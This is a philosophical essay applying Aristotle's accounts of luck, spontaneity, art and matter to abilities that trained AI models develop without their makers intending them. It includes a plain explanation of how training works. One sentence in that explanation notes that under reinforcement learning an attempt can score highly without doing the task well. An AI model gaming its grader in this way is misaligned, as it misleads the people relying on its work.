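# Unintended Capabilities of Trained AI Models and Aristotle's Account of Chance

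## Art, matter and chance in Aristotle, and how a network is trained

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Engineers train the network by running an automatic process that repeatedly adjusts the weights until the program scores well on some task. Neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots, often develop abilities and habits that nobody intended. A model trained on text collected as English may be able to translate French, and a model trained to write software may also be good at breaking into it. The makers may have produced such an ability unintentionally, or it may have come from the material they worked on, or it may have come about by chance.

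In the fourth century BC, Aristotle worked out a vocabulary for such questions in *Physics* II.4–6 (book II, chapters 4 to 6). He asks what people mean when they say that something happened by luck (*tychē*) or spontaneously (*automaton*), using debts, horses and falling stones as examples. Passages of his *Metaphysics* add an account of accidents and of results that can come about with or without a craftsman. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) applies the *Physics* chapters to AI systems, and seems to be the only paper that does. It is about instrumental goals, the intermediate aims (acquiring resources, for example) that help with almost any final aim, and does not discuss how training works. Any judgement in Aristotle's terms about what training produces is therefore an application of his text, which a good reader of Aristotle could dispute.

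### Four kinds of cause

Massie points out in *The Irony of Chance* (2003) that the Greek word behind "cause" began as a legal term for a charge or an accusation. To ask for a cause was to ask what is accountable. Aristotle distinguishes four kinds of cause, and a bronze statue has all of them. Its matter is the bronze. Its form is the shape that makes it a statue. Its moving cause is whatever the change came from, and its end is what the work was for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* explains that the sculptor makes a model, prepares a mould and pours the metal, and that each step makes sense only in view of this end, the statue to come.

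For Aristotle, the moving cause of a statue is most precisely the sculptor's art (*technē*), the knowledge of how to make a certain kind of thing, rather than the sculptor. A man builds because he is a builder, and a builder builds by virtue of the art of building, so the search for the cause should stop at the art. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this kind of explanation makes no reference to anybody's beliefs or wishes. If the art of an AI model's trainers is their knowledge of how to produce a model with chosen abilities, then hoping for an ability they have no idea how to produce does not make it part of their art.

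Aristotle adds that general effects need general causes and particular effects need particular causes. For example, the cause of a statue is a sculptor, and the cause of this statue is this sculptor. So the reason language models translate may differ from the reason a particular model does.

### The builder who plays the flute

If the builder of a house also plays the flute, it is true that a flute-player built the house, but that explains nothing. For Aristotle, the art of building is the proper cause (*per se*) of the house, while the flute-player is an incidental cause (*per accidens*), one that merely coincides with the proper cause. In another of his examples, a sculptor who happens to be Polyclitus makes a statue. One could also say that a pale man, a musical man or a living creature made it. Because such descriptions have no end, Aristotle calls incidental causes indeterminate and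 the proper cause determinate.

Aristotle also recognizes incidental effects. Huismann (2017), in *Aristotle on Accidental Causation*, draws attention to a passage of the *Metaphysics* in which a finished house pleases some people, harms others and benefits others still. Aristotle writes there that the art of building produces none of these effects. They are incidental because they coincide with the house, which is what the art is for.

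Most scholars think the flute-player causes the house in some sense, because the builder and the flute-player are the same person, that person did the work, and a cause is still a cause when it is described unhelpfully. Huismann thinks Aristotle held a starker view, on which an incidental cause contributes nothing to the effect in question, and a proper cause does not produce the incidental effects that accompany its proper one. The best evidence is a sentence in *Physics* II.5 in which Aristotle mentions luck alongside the flute-player and denies that luck is, strictly, the cause of anything. Defenders of the usual view can reply that "strictly" leaves room for luck to be a cause in some looser sense. Huismann admits the difficulty and looks for support in texts without the qualifier.

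Suppose a trained network has an ability that merely coincides with what the trainers' art produces. On Huismann's view, the art did not cause that ability at all, and it remains open whether something else did. On the usual view, the art did cause it, though under a description that explains nothing.

Some incidental causes are closer to their effect than others. Suppose a man has his hair cut and goes outdoors, and the sun and air improve his health. Aristotle would count the sun or the air as a cause of his health, but not the haircut.

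### The money in the marketplace

The central example of *Physics* II.5 is a man who wants to collect money. He goes to the market for another reason, happens to meet the person who can pay him, and collects it. R. P. Hardie and R. K. Gaye translate *tychē* as "chance" and describe the money as subscriptions for a feast. Most modern retellings describe the money as a debt and the event as luck.

Maar (2022), in *What's a chance event?*, applies to the story three conditions that, according to the scholar Panayides, commentators can agree on. One is that the event must be out of the ordinary, and the story meets it because going to the market does not usually get anyone paid. Aristotle says that if the man had always or normally gone there when collecting payments, nobody would attribute the result to luck. He regularly uses the phrase "always or for the most part" to mark what is not due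 to chance, though scholars dispute whether it refers to frequency.

The event must also result incidentally from something done for a purpose. In Maar's version, the man goes to see a play. Aristotle leaves the errand open, suggesting that the man may have wanted to see somebody, or been following or avoiding somebody. Any of these errands would have brought him to the same spot, and none has anything to do with money.

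Finally, the result has to be something that thought or nature could have brought about. People go to places to collect money they are owed, and this man would have gone there for that purpose had he known. Linn (2025) summarizes this condition in *Aristotle and Contemporary Theories of Luck* by saying that a lucky event could have been intended but was not.

This last condition excludes some accidents. In the *Metaphysics* a man digging a hole for a tree finds a treasure, and *Theory of Probability. An Elementary Treatise against a Historical Background* (2018) retells the story, adding "not a rusty nail!" Finding a nail would have been just as unexpected and just as incidental to planting a tree. But nobody digs for rusty nails, so finding one is a mere accident and not chance in Aristotle's strict sense.

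Whether a find is lucky also depends on what the digger knew. Linn considers a gardener who knows where the treasure lies and plants a rosebush there in order to reach it. This gardener is not lucky, though the digging and the find are the same. Engineers who have seen an ability appear in one model and then train a second model in the same way are in a somewhat similar position. They may not want the ability, but they can hardly attribute its appearance in the second model to luck.

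Chance events in Aristotle's sense can still have causes. In II.4 he reports an argument that nothing happens by chance, because every event attributed to chance has some definite cause. For example, a man met his debtor because he wished to go and buy something. Aristotle accepts that such events have causes but still holds that they happen by chance. Each man had a reason for being in the market, and the two reasons together explain the meeting, but neither man came in order to meet the other. Chance in this sense has little to do with randomness in the modern sense. A computer may be able to repeat a training run step by step with the same outcome, but this alone would not show that the outcome didn't happen by chance in Aristotle's sense.

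Aristotle places chance events among the things that are "for the sake of something", but he also insists that they do not happen for the sake of their results. Massie thinks that Aristotle never resolves the tension between these claims and was right not to, and describes chance as a parody of purpose. Linn offers a simpler reading, in which the meeting is "for the sake of something" only in the narrow sense that somebody could have meant it to happen. W. D. Ross, whom Maar quotes, made the similar point that the result looks so much like a goal that an uninformed observer would suspect a purpose behind it. Linn's reading is enough for sorting cases, and it gives a test that one can apply.

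### A tripod, a horse and a stone

In II.6 Aristotle considers results that come about without anyone choosing them. A tripod falls, lands on its feet and can then serve as a seat. A horse comes to a place and is safe because it came, though it did not come for safety. A stone falls and hits a man. Somebody could have aimed at each of these results, by setting down the tripod, leading the horse or throwing the stone, but nobody did. The tripod fell because heavy things fall, and, as Massie explains, reaching the ground is the only end it can have in Aristotle's physics.

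These events are spontaneous, a wider class that includes every case of luck. Aristotle gives three marks of a spontaneous event: it is of a kind that could happen for the sake of something, it does not happen for the sake of what actually results, and its cause is external. Luck also requires that the result be something one could deliberately choose and that the event be due to agents capable of choosing. The money in the market meets both of these further requirements, but the tripod does not. "Chance" is a convenient name for luck and spontaneity together.

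Aristotle also connects the Greek word for spontaneity with the phrase "in vain". If a man takes a walk to move his bowels and it doesn't work, he has walked in vain. Nobody would say that he had bathed in vain because the sun was not eclipsed, since bathing is not a means to an eclipse. The stone that hits the man falls "in vain" in an extended sense, because it does what a means would do although it did not fall for the sake of any end.

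Aristotle argues that children, lower animals such as horses, and lifeless things cannot be lucky because they are incapable of deliberate choice. He starts from the popular opinion that good fortune is the same as happiness, or nearly the same. Happiness consists in doing well, so it is a kind of action. Luck therefore belongs where action belongs, and action of this kind requires deliberate choice. This argument is rather loose because it rests on a popular opinion, but the same conclusion follows from the definition of luck alone. If luck is an incidental outcome of a choice, a thing that makes no choices cannot do anything by luck.

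Protarchus said that the stones of altars are fortunate, because people honour them while treading on other stones. Aristotle accepts this as a metaphor, but he concedes that luck can affect lifeless things when someone dealing with them does something to them by luck. An untrained network can do nothing by luck because it chooses nothing, but its trainers make choices constantly, and luck in what they do can affect the network.

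Aristotle's test for luck is whether the outcome came incidentally from somebody's choice. His model case is the meeting in the market, which no agent aimed at. Fourie traces some unplanned behaviour of AI systems to the crossing of independent chains of causes, such as the training data, a user's request and a limit of the infrastructure, and thinks these cases may be closer to spontaneity than to luck because no agent aimed at the crossing. The market example counts against that reason. Where trainers chose the data and the method, the outcome may still be a matter of luck, for the trainers rather than the network.

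Luck is good or bad depending on the result. Aristotle reserves "good fortune" and "ill fortune" for results of some size, and he counts a person who narrowly escapes disaster as fortunate. Modern philosophers of luck still debate whether a result must matter to somebody to count as lucky, and Grgić (2025) draws on Aristotle to address the question in *Aristotle's Tyche and Real Luck*. A result need not be desirable to be of a kind that someone could aim at. The falling stone qualifies because an enemy could have thrown it, and a model's unplanned skill at breaking into computers qualifies because some people would pay for it.

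Things that come to be contrary to nature, such as a deformed calf, do not fit neatly under either luck or spontaneity. People attribute them to spontaneity, not luck. Aristotle agrees that they are not due to luck, but says they are not quite spontaneous either, because the cause is internal. The calf is deformed because something went differently in the process that was forming it, not because something outside struck it.

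### How a network comes by its abilities

A network begins as a fixed arrangement of arithmetic operations and a list of weights, often billions of them, with random starting values. The program takes in numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products, applies some simple functions, and repeats this through many layers to produce output that is at first just noise.

For a language model the data are text, cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a stretch of text and puts out a probability for every token that could come next. The training program then compares this output with the token that really came next and computes a penalty, the loss:

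loss = −log(probability of the token that really came next)

Using natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.7 if the network gave the right token a probability of 0.5, about 4.6 if it gave it a probability of 0.01, and zero if it gave it a probability of 1.

Calculus then gives, for each weight, the slope of the loss: how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. The program moves every weight a small step downhill:

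new weight = old weight − step size × slope

Then it repeats the step with another batch of text. A large training run does this many times, over more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes. One number, the random seed, typically fixes the random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data.

The trainers choose the layout, the text, the score and the step size, but no one writes down a rule of grammar or the capital of France at any point in this loop. Anything that helps lower the loss on that text can end up in the weights, whether or not the trainers had it in mind, and so may some things that do not help.

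Two further stages usually follow. In fine-tuning, the trainers continue training the model on a much smaller set of examples, perhaps a few thousand questions with good answers, so that it answers requests instead of just continuing text. In reinforcement learning, the model produces whole attempts at a task instead of matching existing text, and a grader scores them. The grader may be a person, another model or an automatic check, such as a test of whether a piece of software runs. The training program then adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. These adjustments depend only on the scores, and an attempt can score highly without doing the task well.

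Training produces a file of weights, and with it a set of capabilities, which are lasting powers to do certain things. Aristotle's account of chance fits these imperfectly, because his examples are single events, such as a meeting or a fall, while a capability lasts. The natural solution is to apply his account to how the capability comes to be. Similarly, finding a treasure is a matter of luck even though the finder stays rich.

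### What counts as art and what counts as matter

The art is the trainers' knowledge of how to produce a model with chosen abilities, and the product is the trained model. The loop of small adjustments is best thought of as the trainers' instrument. A workable assumption is that the matter is the untrained network, with its starting weights, together with the training data.

It is debatable whether the training data count as matter. Aristotle defines matter as that out of which a thing comes to be and which persists in it, as bronze persists in a statue. The network's layout persists in the trained model, but most of the training text does not, at least not as text. The text changes the weights during training and is then no longer used, so it seems more like a mould, which gives shape, than like bronze. Fourie instead identifies the matter as silicon, electricity and hardware, and arranges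 it in layers. Hardware is matter for the computing infrastructure, the infrastructure is matter for the trained model, and the model is matter for the service that a company builds on it. Data are not a separate layer in this account.

Aristotle uses "matter" broadly, counting letters as the matter of syllables and premises as the matter of a conclusion. He also calls matter a relative term, with a special matter for each form, and says that some arts make their material while others make it serviceable. Trainers do both with their data, commissioning some of it and collecting and filtering the rest. If the data are matter, an ability that the model picked up from them may belong to the matter. If the data are more like a mould, the ability came from something that shapes the product, and it lies closer to the trainers' art because they chose the mould.

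### Five questions and seven verdicts

The chapters of the *Physics* supply five questions that one can put to a debt, a tripod or a language model.

1. Does the outcome follow always or for the most part? If it does, chance is out of the running. People put frequent rain in summer down to coincidence, Aristotle observes, but not frequent rain in winter.
2. Is it of a kind someone could aim at? This separates the treasure from the rusty nail.
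3. Did anyone aim at it? The person who counts is the one whose action led to the outcome, and what that person knew is part of the answer.
4. What is its proper cause, under the most precise description? "The company trained it" is an answer of the flute-player's sort. A good answer names the feature of the art, the network or the data that explains the ability.
5. Does that cause lie inside the thing or outside it? The source of a house is outside the house, in the builder. Some matter, such as a sick body, can start a change by itself.

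A regular outcome may be what the maker aimed at, something that aim required, or just what such material does. The third possibility needs a defence, because Aristotle argues in II.8 that animals' teeth regularly grow where they are useful, that nothing regular is a coincidence, and that things are either coincidences or for an end. Taken literally, this argument rules out a regular result that serves no end. But II.9 places necessity in the matter, and Fourie recalls the wooden bed, which burns because it is wood, not because it is a bed. Wood burns regularly, but no carpenter builds a bed for that purpose.

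Seven verdicts are then available. An outcome can earn more than one of them under different descriptions.

- **Product of art:** the makers aimed at the result and their knowledge accounts for it, as the art of building accounts for a house.
- **Luck:** the result came incidentally from a chosen action and is of a kind that someone could have chosen to bring about, like the money in the market.
- **Spontaneity:** the result looks like something aimed at, but no choice led to it, as with the tripod that landed on its feet.
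- **Mere accident:** a coincidence of a kind that nobody would aim at, like the rusty nail.
- **By-product of matter:** a regular result of what the material is like, serving no end, as when the bed burns.
- **Conditionally necessary means:** something that must be present if the maker is to reach a given end, as a saw has to be of iron in order to cut.
- **Failure of art:** a result that misses what the maker was trying to produce, as when a doctor pours out the wrong dose.

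## The confectioner whose sweets happen to be healthy

A confectioner aims to make something pleasant to eat, and what he makes also happens to be healthy. Aristotle gives this case in *Metaphysics* E.2 (the second chapter of book VI), shortly after the example of a house that pleases some people and harms others. He says that in a sense the confectioner makes something healthy, but strictly speaking he does not. The confectioner resembles a company that trains an AI model more closely than the man in the marketplace does, because the confectioner uses his art successfully and his product also has a property he never planned.

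The chapter is about being and uses crafts only as evidence. Aristotle has distinguished several senses of "is", including the incidental sense, as when a man is pale or a builder is a doctor. He wants to show that no branch of knowledge studies what "is" in this sense. A builder does not produce all the attributes that come into being with a house, since they are endless. For example, the house differs from every other thing in existence, but the builder does not produce that difference. In a parallel passage in book XI of the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle adds weaving and shoemaking, and says that each craft is concerned only with its own proper end. Architecture is not concerned with whether the people who use the house will have a painful life in it.

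A modern architect might object that architecture is about how people live in a house. If so, architecture now has a wider end than the one Aristotle had in mind, and more of the house's attributes belong to the art.

E.2 also mentions a builder who cures someone because he happens to be a doctor. Medicine is the proper cause of this cure, and the only coincidence is that one man has both arts. The confectioner has only one art, and the coincidence is that his product is both sweet and wholesome. So before calling a model's unplanned ability incidental, one should check whether a second art produced it. Suppose a company trains a model to write software and finds that it is also good at chemistry. If a contractor supplied exercises designed to teach chemistry, the contractor's art produced the ability. If nobody designed any of the training to teach chemistry, the company is in the confectioner's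 position.

### Why no art or science covers it

Aristotle explains the confectioner by the general claim that, while other things have faculties that produce them, "there corresponds no determinate art nor faculty" to incidental results. Medicine is an art that produces health, so he must mean that no art produces health as an incidental result of making pleasant food. A confectioner who had such an art could make healthy sweets on request and teach an apprentice to do the same, but he would then be practising a kind of medicine.

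Scholars disagree about the related word "indeterminate", which Aristotle applies to incidental causes and to chance. *Aristotle on the indetermination of accidental causes and chance* reports two readings: that nothing causally determines the effect, or that the possible causes are potentially infinite in number. The second reading suits the confectioner better. Nothing in the example suggests that the sweets became wholesome without a cause, and pleasant food can turn out wholesome for any number of reasons, such as the honey in it or the small portions, none of which follows from its being pleasant.

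There is no science of the incidental for a similar reason. Aristotle calls incidental whatever holds neither always nor for the most part, such as cold weather in the dog-days, the hottest part of summer, when sultry heat is normal. Science deals only with what holds always or for the most part, because otherwise nobody could learn it or teach it. His example of something teachable is that honey-water helps a patient with a fever. An exception to this is incidental only if it fits no rule. If honey-water regularly failed on the day of the new moon, that would itself be a rule and would belong to science.

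The same reasoning applies to training. Suppose an ability turns up in a few models, and engineers later find that it appears whenever the data include a lot of chess commentary. The ability is still rare among trained models in general, but it is regular among models trained on a lot of chess commentary, and one engineer can teach that rule to another.

Honey-water also raises a difficulty for the example of the confectioner, though Aristotle does not connect the two. If a confectioner sells honey-water to feverish customers, it will do them good for the most part, so by the test of regularity its wholesomeness is not incidental. Yet he is aiming at pleasure, and his art has nothing to do with fevers. The natural solution is to specify what the wholesomeness is incidental to. It is incidental to the drink as a sweet, since most sweets do nothing for a fever, but not to the drink as honey-water.

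Counting cases does not always settle whether something is incidental. José María Llovet (2024), in *Aristotle on the Efficiency of Accidental Causes*, points out that even if every president of the United States were a man, this would be accidental, because nothing about the office requires it. Similarly, all of today's language models might share some ability only because their makers trained them on similar text. A proper cause can also fail most of the time, as when a doctor treats only patients with incurable diseases.

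At the start of the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle contrasts art with experience. Someone with experience knows that a remedy helped Callias, Socrates and others with the same illness, while someone with the art of medicine knows that it helps everyone of a certain constitution, and why. Only the person with the art can teach. This is a demanding standard for AI trainers, who often know that a method works but not why. Applied strictly, it may mean that even some abilities trainers aim at and reliably get come from experience rather than art. But Aristotle says in book VII that making can also proceed from a faculty or from thought, not only from art.

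Aristotle writes a chapter about the incidental even though he denies that there is a science of it. *Lo que es por accidente y sus diversas causas en Metafísica E*, a study of E.2 and E.3, concludes that philosophy can discuss the incidental only at second order, by explaining what it is and why no science studies it. This explanation does not help anyone predict a particular case, but people can still take precautions. As Llovet observes, nobody can foresee everything that might happen with a knife within a small child's reach, but everyone knows that a fatal accident is possible. Similarly, a company that tests a model for dangerous abilities before release has no science of what will turn up, but it can list abilities it would not want to find.

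### A lasting attribute instead of an event

The market story is about an event, so one can apply it to a capability only by looking at how the capability arose. But a capability may build up over thousands of training steps rather than arise on a single occasion.

E.2 needs no such adjustment, because it is about attributes that a product has once it is finished. A wholesome sweet is wholesome before anyone eats it, since being wholesome is a power to do people good. A capability is likewise a power that a model has even when nobody is using the model. The pleasantness of the house is slightly different, because it depends on who lives there. Similarly, whether a model's ability is useful or harmful depends on who uses it, but whether the model has the ability does not.

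One remark in E.2 fits training less well. Aristotle says that things that "are" in other senses come into being by a process, while incidental things do not. There is a process of making the sweet, but no further process of making it wholesome. Engineers can save copies of a neural network's weights during training and test each one, and they may find an unplanned ability improving from one copy to the next, which looks very much like a process. Aristotle could reply that training is a single process with a single end, and that the ability merely accompanies it. That reply is plausible if the ability did nothing to lower the loss, but less so if it helped, because the adjustments to the weights would then have promoted it, even though no person did.

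E.2 also covers more than luck, because Aristotle does not ask there whether anyone could have aimed at the result. Doctors aim at health, so wholesomeness is the kind of result that can come about by luck. Nobody would build a house to make it different from everything else in existence, so that difference is an accident but not a matter of luck.

The five questions lead to different classifications for a single batch of sweets and for a recipe. Sweets are not wholesome always or for the most part. Somebody could aim to make them wholesome, but the confectioner did not. The art of confectionery is the proper cause of the sweet, but its wholesomeness comes from its ingredients. The honey is inside the sweet, although an external agent, the confectioner, put it there. A single batch that turns out wholesome is therefore a piece of luck. If a recipe gives the same result every time, the wholesomeness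 is no longer luck and is better classed as a by-product of matter.

### What "in a sense" concedes

Aristotle grants that the confectioner makes the wholesome thing in a sense, and scholars disagree about how much he is granting.

Huismann thinks that Aristotle grants almost nothing by calling the confectioner an incidental cause. A red book is a book, but a forged banknote is not a banknote, and Huismann thinks that "accidental cause", another translation of the same phrase, works like "forged banknote". It refers to something that coincides with a cause and is not itself a cause. Likewise, the wholesomeness of the sweet is an "accidental effect" because it coincides with what the confectioner produces but is not produced by him. Huismann finds a parallel in the *Posterior Analytics*, where Aristotle says that people who know accidentally that something exists do not even know that it exists.

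Much of the case rests on the sentence about the house, and the translation matters. In W. D. Ross's English, the science of building "does not aim at producing any of these attributes", so it could still produce them without aiming at them. In Christopher Kirwan's version, which Huismann uses and which is closer to the Greek, the art of building is not productive of any of them. Huismann argues that Aristotle does not mean only the attributes he lists, such as being pleasant or harmful. Huismann considers the list arbitrary and says Aristotle must have had others in mind, because pleasing some people and harming others would not make a house different from everything else.

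Huismann's *The Nature of Accidental Causation* (2024), a book chapter, again argues that incidental causes do not cause anything. Another chapter, Huismann's *The Causal Profile of Lucky Occurrences* (2024), extends the argument to luck. On this account, lucky events have no cause, and when Aristotle seems to give them one, he means only that it is as if something had caused them.

David Charles, John Dudley and R. J. Hankinson, whom Huismann quotes as opponents, hold the usual view that incidental causes are causes. Charles takes the proper cause to be the description most directly connected with the effect. Dudley holds that it is equally true that the sculptor causes the statue and that Polyclitus, who is the sculptor, causes it. Hankinson adds that if one only wants to indicate who made the statue, one may as well call him the man in the beret.

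Several texts support them. In *Physics* II.3 Aristotle includes incidental causes among the ways of being a cause, and says that Polyclitus is in one way the cause of the statue. In E.2 he says that the confectioner in a sense makes the wholesome thing. In *Metaphysics* V.30 he says that a storm is the cause of a man's arriving in Aegina by accident, having carried him off course. This is hard to reconcile with the view that accidental outcomes have no cause, though Huismann could perhaps reply that the storm properly causes the ship to drift, and that arriving in Aegina merely coincides with drifting.

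The two sides are partly talking about different things. The sweet and the wholesome thing are one object, so whoever made the sweet made the wholesome thing, just as the man in the beret made the statue, but it is less obvious that he made it wholesome. The examples of Polyclitus and the beret involve one maker under two names, while the confectioner's case involves an extra attribute of the product. Giving the confectioner another name does not connect him with health. To connect them, one has to describe something he did, such as adding honey, and his art does not include knowing that honey is good for people.

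Llovet takes a position in between. He agrees with Huismann about the flute-player but thinks that going to the market really does bring about the meeting with the debtor, though it need not do so always or for the most part. The meeting also has no proper cause for going to the market to coincide with, since nothing regularly makes people run into their debtors.

Llovet also imagines a builder who puts a house on a hill, where it gets sun for most of the day, and a person who is always cold and finds the house pleasant. The hill and the sun fully explain the warmth, and the house's pleasantness for this person is an accident only in relation to what the builder was trying to do. This fits E.2 fairly well, because Aristotle says there that wholesomeness and its cause are both incidental, not that wholesomeness has no cause. Later in the chapter he traces the incidental to matter.

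### One model with two abilities

Suppose a company trains a model to summarise court judgments. The model does this well, and it can also tell which judge wrote an unsigned judgment, an ability nobody at the company wanted or expected.

On Huismann's view, the company's art produced the ability to summarise but not the ability to identify judges, which merely coincides with it in one set of weights. The unexpected ability may still have a proper cause, and Huismann's test for finding it is that a cause must be commensurate with its effect. In his example, a bull in Pamplona charges at a man in a burgundy shirt. Assuming that bulls charge at red, burgundy is too specific to be the cause, because the bull would also have charged at a scarlet shirt. Being coloured is too general, because the bull would not have charged at a blue one. The cause is that the shirt was red. As an explanation of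 the model's ability to identify judges, "the company trained it" is too general, and the exact list of files in the training data is too specific. "The company trained it on many judgments with the judges' names attached" may be about right.

On the view of Charles, Dudley and Hankinson, the company caused both abilities because the same training run produced them. Describing the run as training in summarising explains only the summaries, but to explain the identifications we have to describe it as training on signed judgments.

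An engineer would therefore look for the same thing on either view, and the company could test for it by removing the names and retraining the model. If the new model summarised as well as the old one but could no longer identify judges, then that ability had depended on the names, and the model had not needed them to learn to summarise.

The views differ on whether the company produced the ability to identify judges. The usual view is that it did, which is closer to how people ordinarily talk. Huismann holds that it did not, which seems truer to Aristotle's sentence about the house. Huismann's view also keeps trainers from taking credit for abilities they had no idea how to produce. But it does not free them from blame, just as a confectioner whose sweets poison people is still to blame even though poisoning is no part of confectionery.

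### Whether a single attribute can fall outside the art

Huismann's view concerns attributes and effects. Papandreou (2021), in *Aristotle's Take on Inadvertently Made Objects*, reaches a related conclusion about whole objects. An artefact in Aristotle's strict sense comes about through art, so an unintended product of human activity is not an artefact. A trail that forms because many walkers happen to choose the same path is not an artefact, but it is still a trail. A thing is a seat or a threshold because of how its parts are arranged, and parts can come to be arranged that way without anyone intending it. According to Papandreou, intentions matter to whether a thing is an artefact, but not to what kind of thing it is. If the same holds for abilities, an ability that nobody intended is as real as one that somebody trained for.

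Papandreou also discusses the philosopher Lopes's distinction between accidental and incidental creation. In accidental creation, someone makes one thing by failing to make another, as when the inventor of the adhesive on Post-it notes was trying to make something else. In incidental creation, someone makes one thing by succeeding in making another. The cases of the confectioner and the judges resemble incidental creation, because the sweets are good sweets and the summaries are good summaries.

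Another philosopher, Juvshik, argues that in both kinds of creation the real maker is whoever later sees a use for the thing. Papandreou replies that for Aristotle, finding a use creates nothing new. A rock that someone uses as a doorstop is still a rock, because the rock has not changed. Someone who finds a new use for a finished model by wording a request cleverly also creates nothing new, because the weights stay the same. Training does change the weights, so an ability that arises in training is more than a use somebody found later.

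These arguments do not apply directly to a single ability, because an ability is not an object. Papandreou's *Artefacts as Hylomorphic Compounds* (2023) distinguishes an artefact coming into existence from something merely acquiring a property. A finished house is a new thing, whereas a pale man who gets a tan is the same man with a new colour. By this standard the model may be an artefact, but neither of its abilities is, not even the one the company intended.

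An art can nevertheless produce an attribute, as medicine makes people healthy without making the people themselves. We can therefore ask whether the art that made an artefact also produced each of its attributes, as Aristotle does with the house in E.2. So a model can be an artefact in the strict sense even if the art that made it did not produce one of its abilities. This is easier to see in fine-tuning, where trainers give a new ability to an existing model, much as a doctor gives health to an existing patient.

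This conclusion does not extend to attributes that follow from what the art makes. In *Metaphysics* V.30 Aristotle describes a second sense of "accident": an attribute that a thing has in virtue of itself but that is not part of its essence, as a triangle has angles that add up to two right angles. A carpenter who makes a triangular frame makes one with such angles, whether or not he has heard of the theorem. Perhaps no model could summarise judgments well without learning the habits of individual judges. If so, the ability to identify judges would follow from the ability to summarise, and although nobody intended it, it would not be incidental in the way that wholesomeness is incidental to sweets.

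It is also unclear how to count abilities. Summarising judgments and identifying judges look like two abilities because people have different uses for them, but the same weights may produce both, and one could describe both as a single ability to follow legal prose closely. If the company had said it wanted a generally capable model, nearly any useful ability would have fallen under its aim. But such an aim would not make those abilities products of art, just as a confectioner who hopes his sweets will be good for people in every way still cannot say which of them will help with a fever.

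## The patient who recovers without a doctor

The confectioner's sweets would not exist without his art, even if their wholesomeness is no part of it. But while some patients recover because a doctor treats them, others recover without a doctor. In *Metaphysics* Z.7 and Z.9 (chapters 7 and 9 of book VII), Aristotle asks why health can come about with or without art, while a house requires it. He explains the difference by the matter involved, so the two chapters are directly relevant to the suspicion that a network's data or starting weights, and not the trainers' knowledge, produced some ability.

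### From health back to warmth

In art, the process starts from the form of the product, which the maker has in mind. A doctor knows what health is and reasons backwards from it. If the patient is to be healthy, his body must be in a uniform state, and for that it must be warm. The doctor continues until he reaches something he can do himself, such as rubbing the patient. The steps then happen in the opposite order. The rubbing warms the body, the warmth makes its state uniform, and the patient gets well.

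Aristotle calls the first half of this process thinking and the second half making, and only the thinking needs a doctor. The making begins with warmth, which can have the same effect on the body whether it comes from a doctor's hands, a hot bath or the sun. Aristotle says that when health comes about spontaneously, it starts from the step with which a doctor would have begun the making.

Aristotle adds that nothing can come to be unless part of it already exists. One such part is the matter, which is there throughout and becomes the product. He also says that warmth in the body is either a part of health or leads to a part of health. Stephen Menn, in *The Aim and the Argument of Aristotle's Metaphysics*, takes this second kind of part to explain spontaneous recovery. Part of health is present first, and it starts the same motion that the medical art would have started.

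### Why stones do not become a house

In Z.9, Aristotle explains why a house cannot arise in the same way. Some matter cannot set itself in motion, and matter that can may still be unable to move in the way the product requires. Many things, he remarks, can move by themselves but cannot dance. Similarly, stones can fall but cannot arrange themselves into walls. Some things will therefore never exist unless somebody has the art of making them, while others will exist without it.

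On this account, a product of art can come about without the art under two conditions. The matter must be able to move itself in the particular way required, and it must already contain a part of the product. The second condition is useful only if that part has to be active, as warmth is in a body that recovers its health. A heap of stones contains no such part of a house. If "part" could just mean the matter, the condition would exclude nothing, because stones are already part of the house they will become.

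Something that moves "by itself" can still have an outside cause. Aristotle says the motion may start from a part of the product or from other things that lack the art. The sun may warm the patient, but nobody has to guide what happens in the body afterwards. A wall, by contrast, needs a builder to place every stone, and it stays unfinished if he stops halfway.

According to Menn, Aristotle wrote Z.7–9 to answer the Platonists, who held that a horse or a house can come to be only if a separate, eternal form of it already exists. Aristotle replies that a parent or a craftsman is enough. Spontaneous production is a difficulty for this reply because it involves neither, and in Z.9 he responds that some part of the result is already present. Menn also observes that the difference between luck and spontaneity doesn't affect this causal account, since it concerns only how the event relates to human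 interests. A patient who goes to sit in the sun to watch a procession and recovers does so by luck, while one who recovers because the clouds part as he sleeps does so spontaneously, but the warmth acts on both bodies in the same way.

The five questions work well enough for the patient at the procession. Watching processions does not usually cure people. Recovery is something people aim at, but this patient was not aiming at it. The proper cause is warmth acting on a body in that condition. It is harder to say whether the cause is internal, because the sun is outside the patient and the body's response to warmth is inside. In the *Physics* an external cause is one of the marks of spontaneity, so strictly only the arrival of the warmth was lucky, and the recovery then followed from what the body is like. If most people with the same illness recover within a week whatever they do, their recovery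 is not due to chance, and Aristotle would say that they recover by nature. None of the seven verdicts covers that case, because a living body has an end of its own, unlike an artefact in Aristotle's view.

### Ends that luck can reach

In *Posterior Analytics* II.11 (English translation at the Logos Library), Aristotle says that some products of human thought, such as houses and statues, are never due to chance, while others, such as health and safety, may be. The horse whose coming happened to save it was safe by chance.

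*Nicomachean Ethics* VI.4 seems to give luck a wider scope. Aristotle says there that art and luck are in a sense concerned with the same things, and he quotes the tragic poet Agathon, who wrote that art loves luck and luck loves art. Art deals with things that can either be or not be and that have their source in a maker, not with what happens by necessity or by nature. A house is such a thing, so Agathon's line, taken alone, would imply that a house can come about by luck. The simplest way to reconcile the passages is to say that luck is concerned with the same things as art but produces only those ends that the matter can largely bring about by itself.

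That may still be too strict about houses. A landslide could pile rocks into a shelter from the rain. This would not refute Z.9, since the slope would have arranged the rocks and not any power of their own, but it suggests that "never" is an exaggeration. Aristotle could reply that a rough shelter is much simpler than a house, which needs many parts in the right order.

At the start of the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle quotes another saying, from Polus, a teacher of rhetoric, that experience made art and inexperience made luck. An untrained healer who tries one thing after another may happen to cure a patient with warmth. After enough patients he will use warmth on purpose, so the next recovery won't be luck.

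### Matter as the cause of the incidental

E.2, the chapter with the confectioner, directly supports the idea that matter is responsible for what art does not cover. Aristotle argues there that most things happen only for the most part, not always and of necessity, so there must be exceptions, as when a pale man happens to be musical. He concludes that the cause of the accidental must be matter, which can be otherwise than it usually is. Z.7 helps explain why he picks matter. Aristotle says there that everything art or nature produces can either be or not be, and that this capacity is the matter in it.

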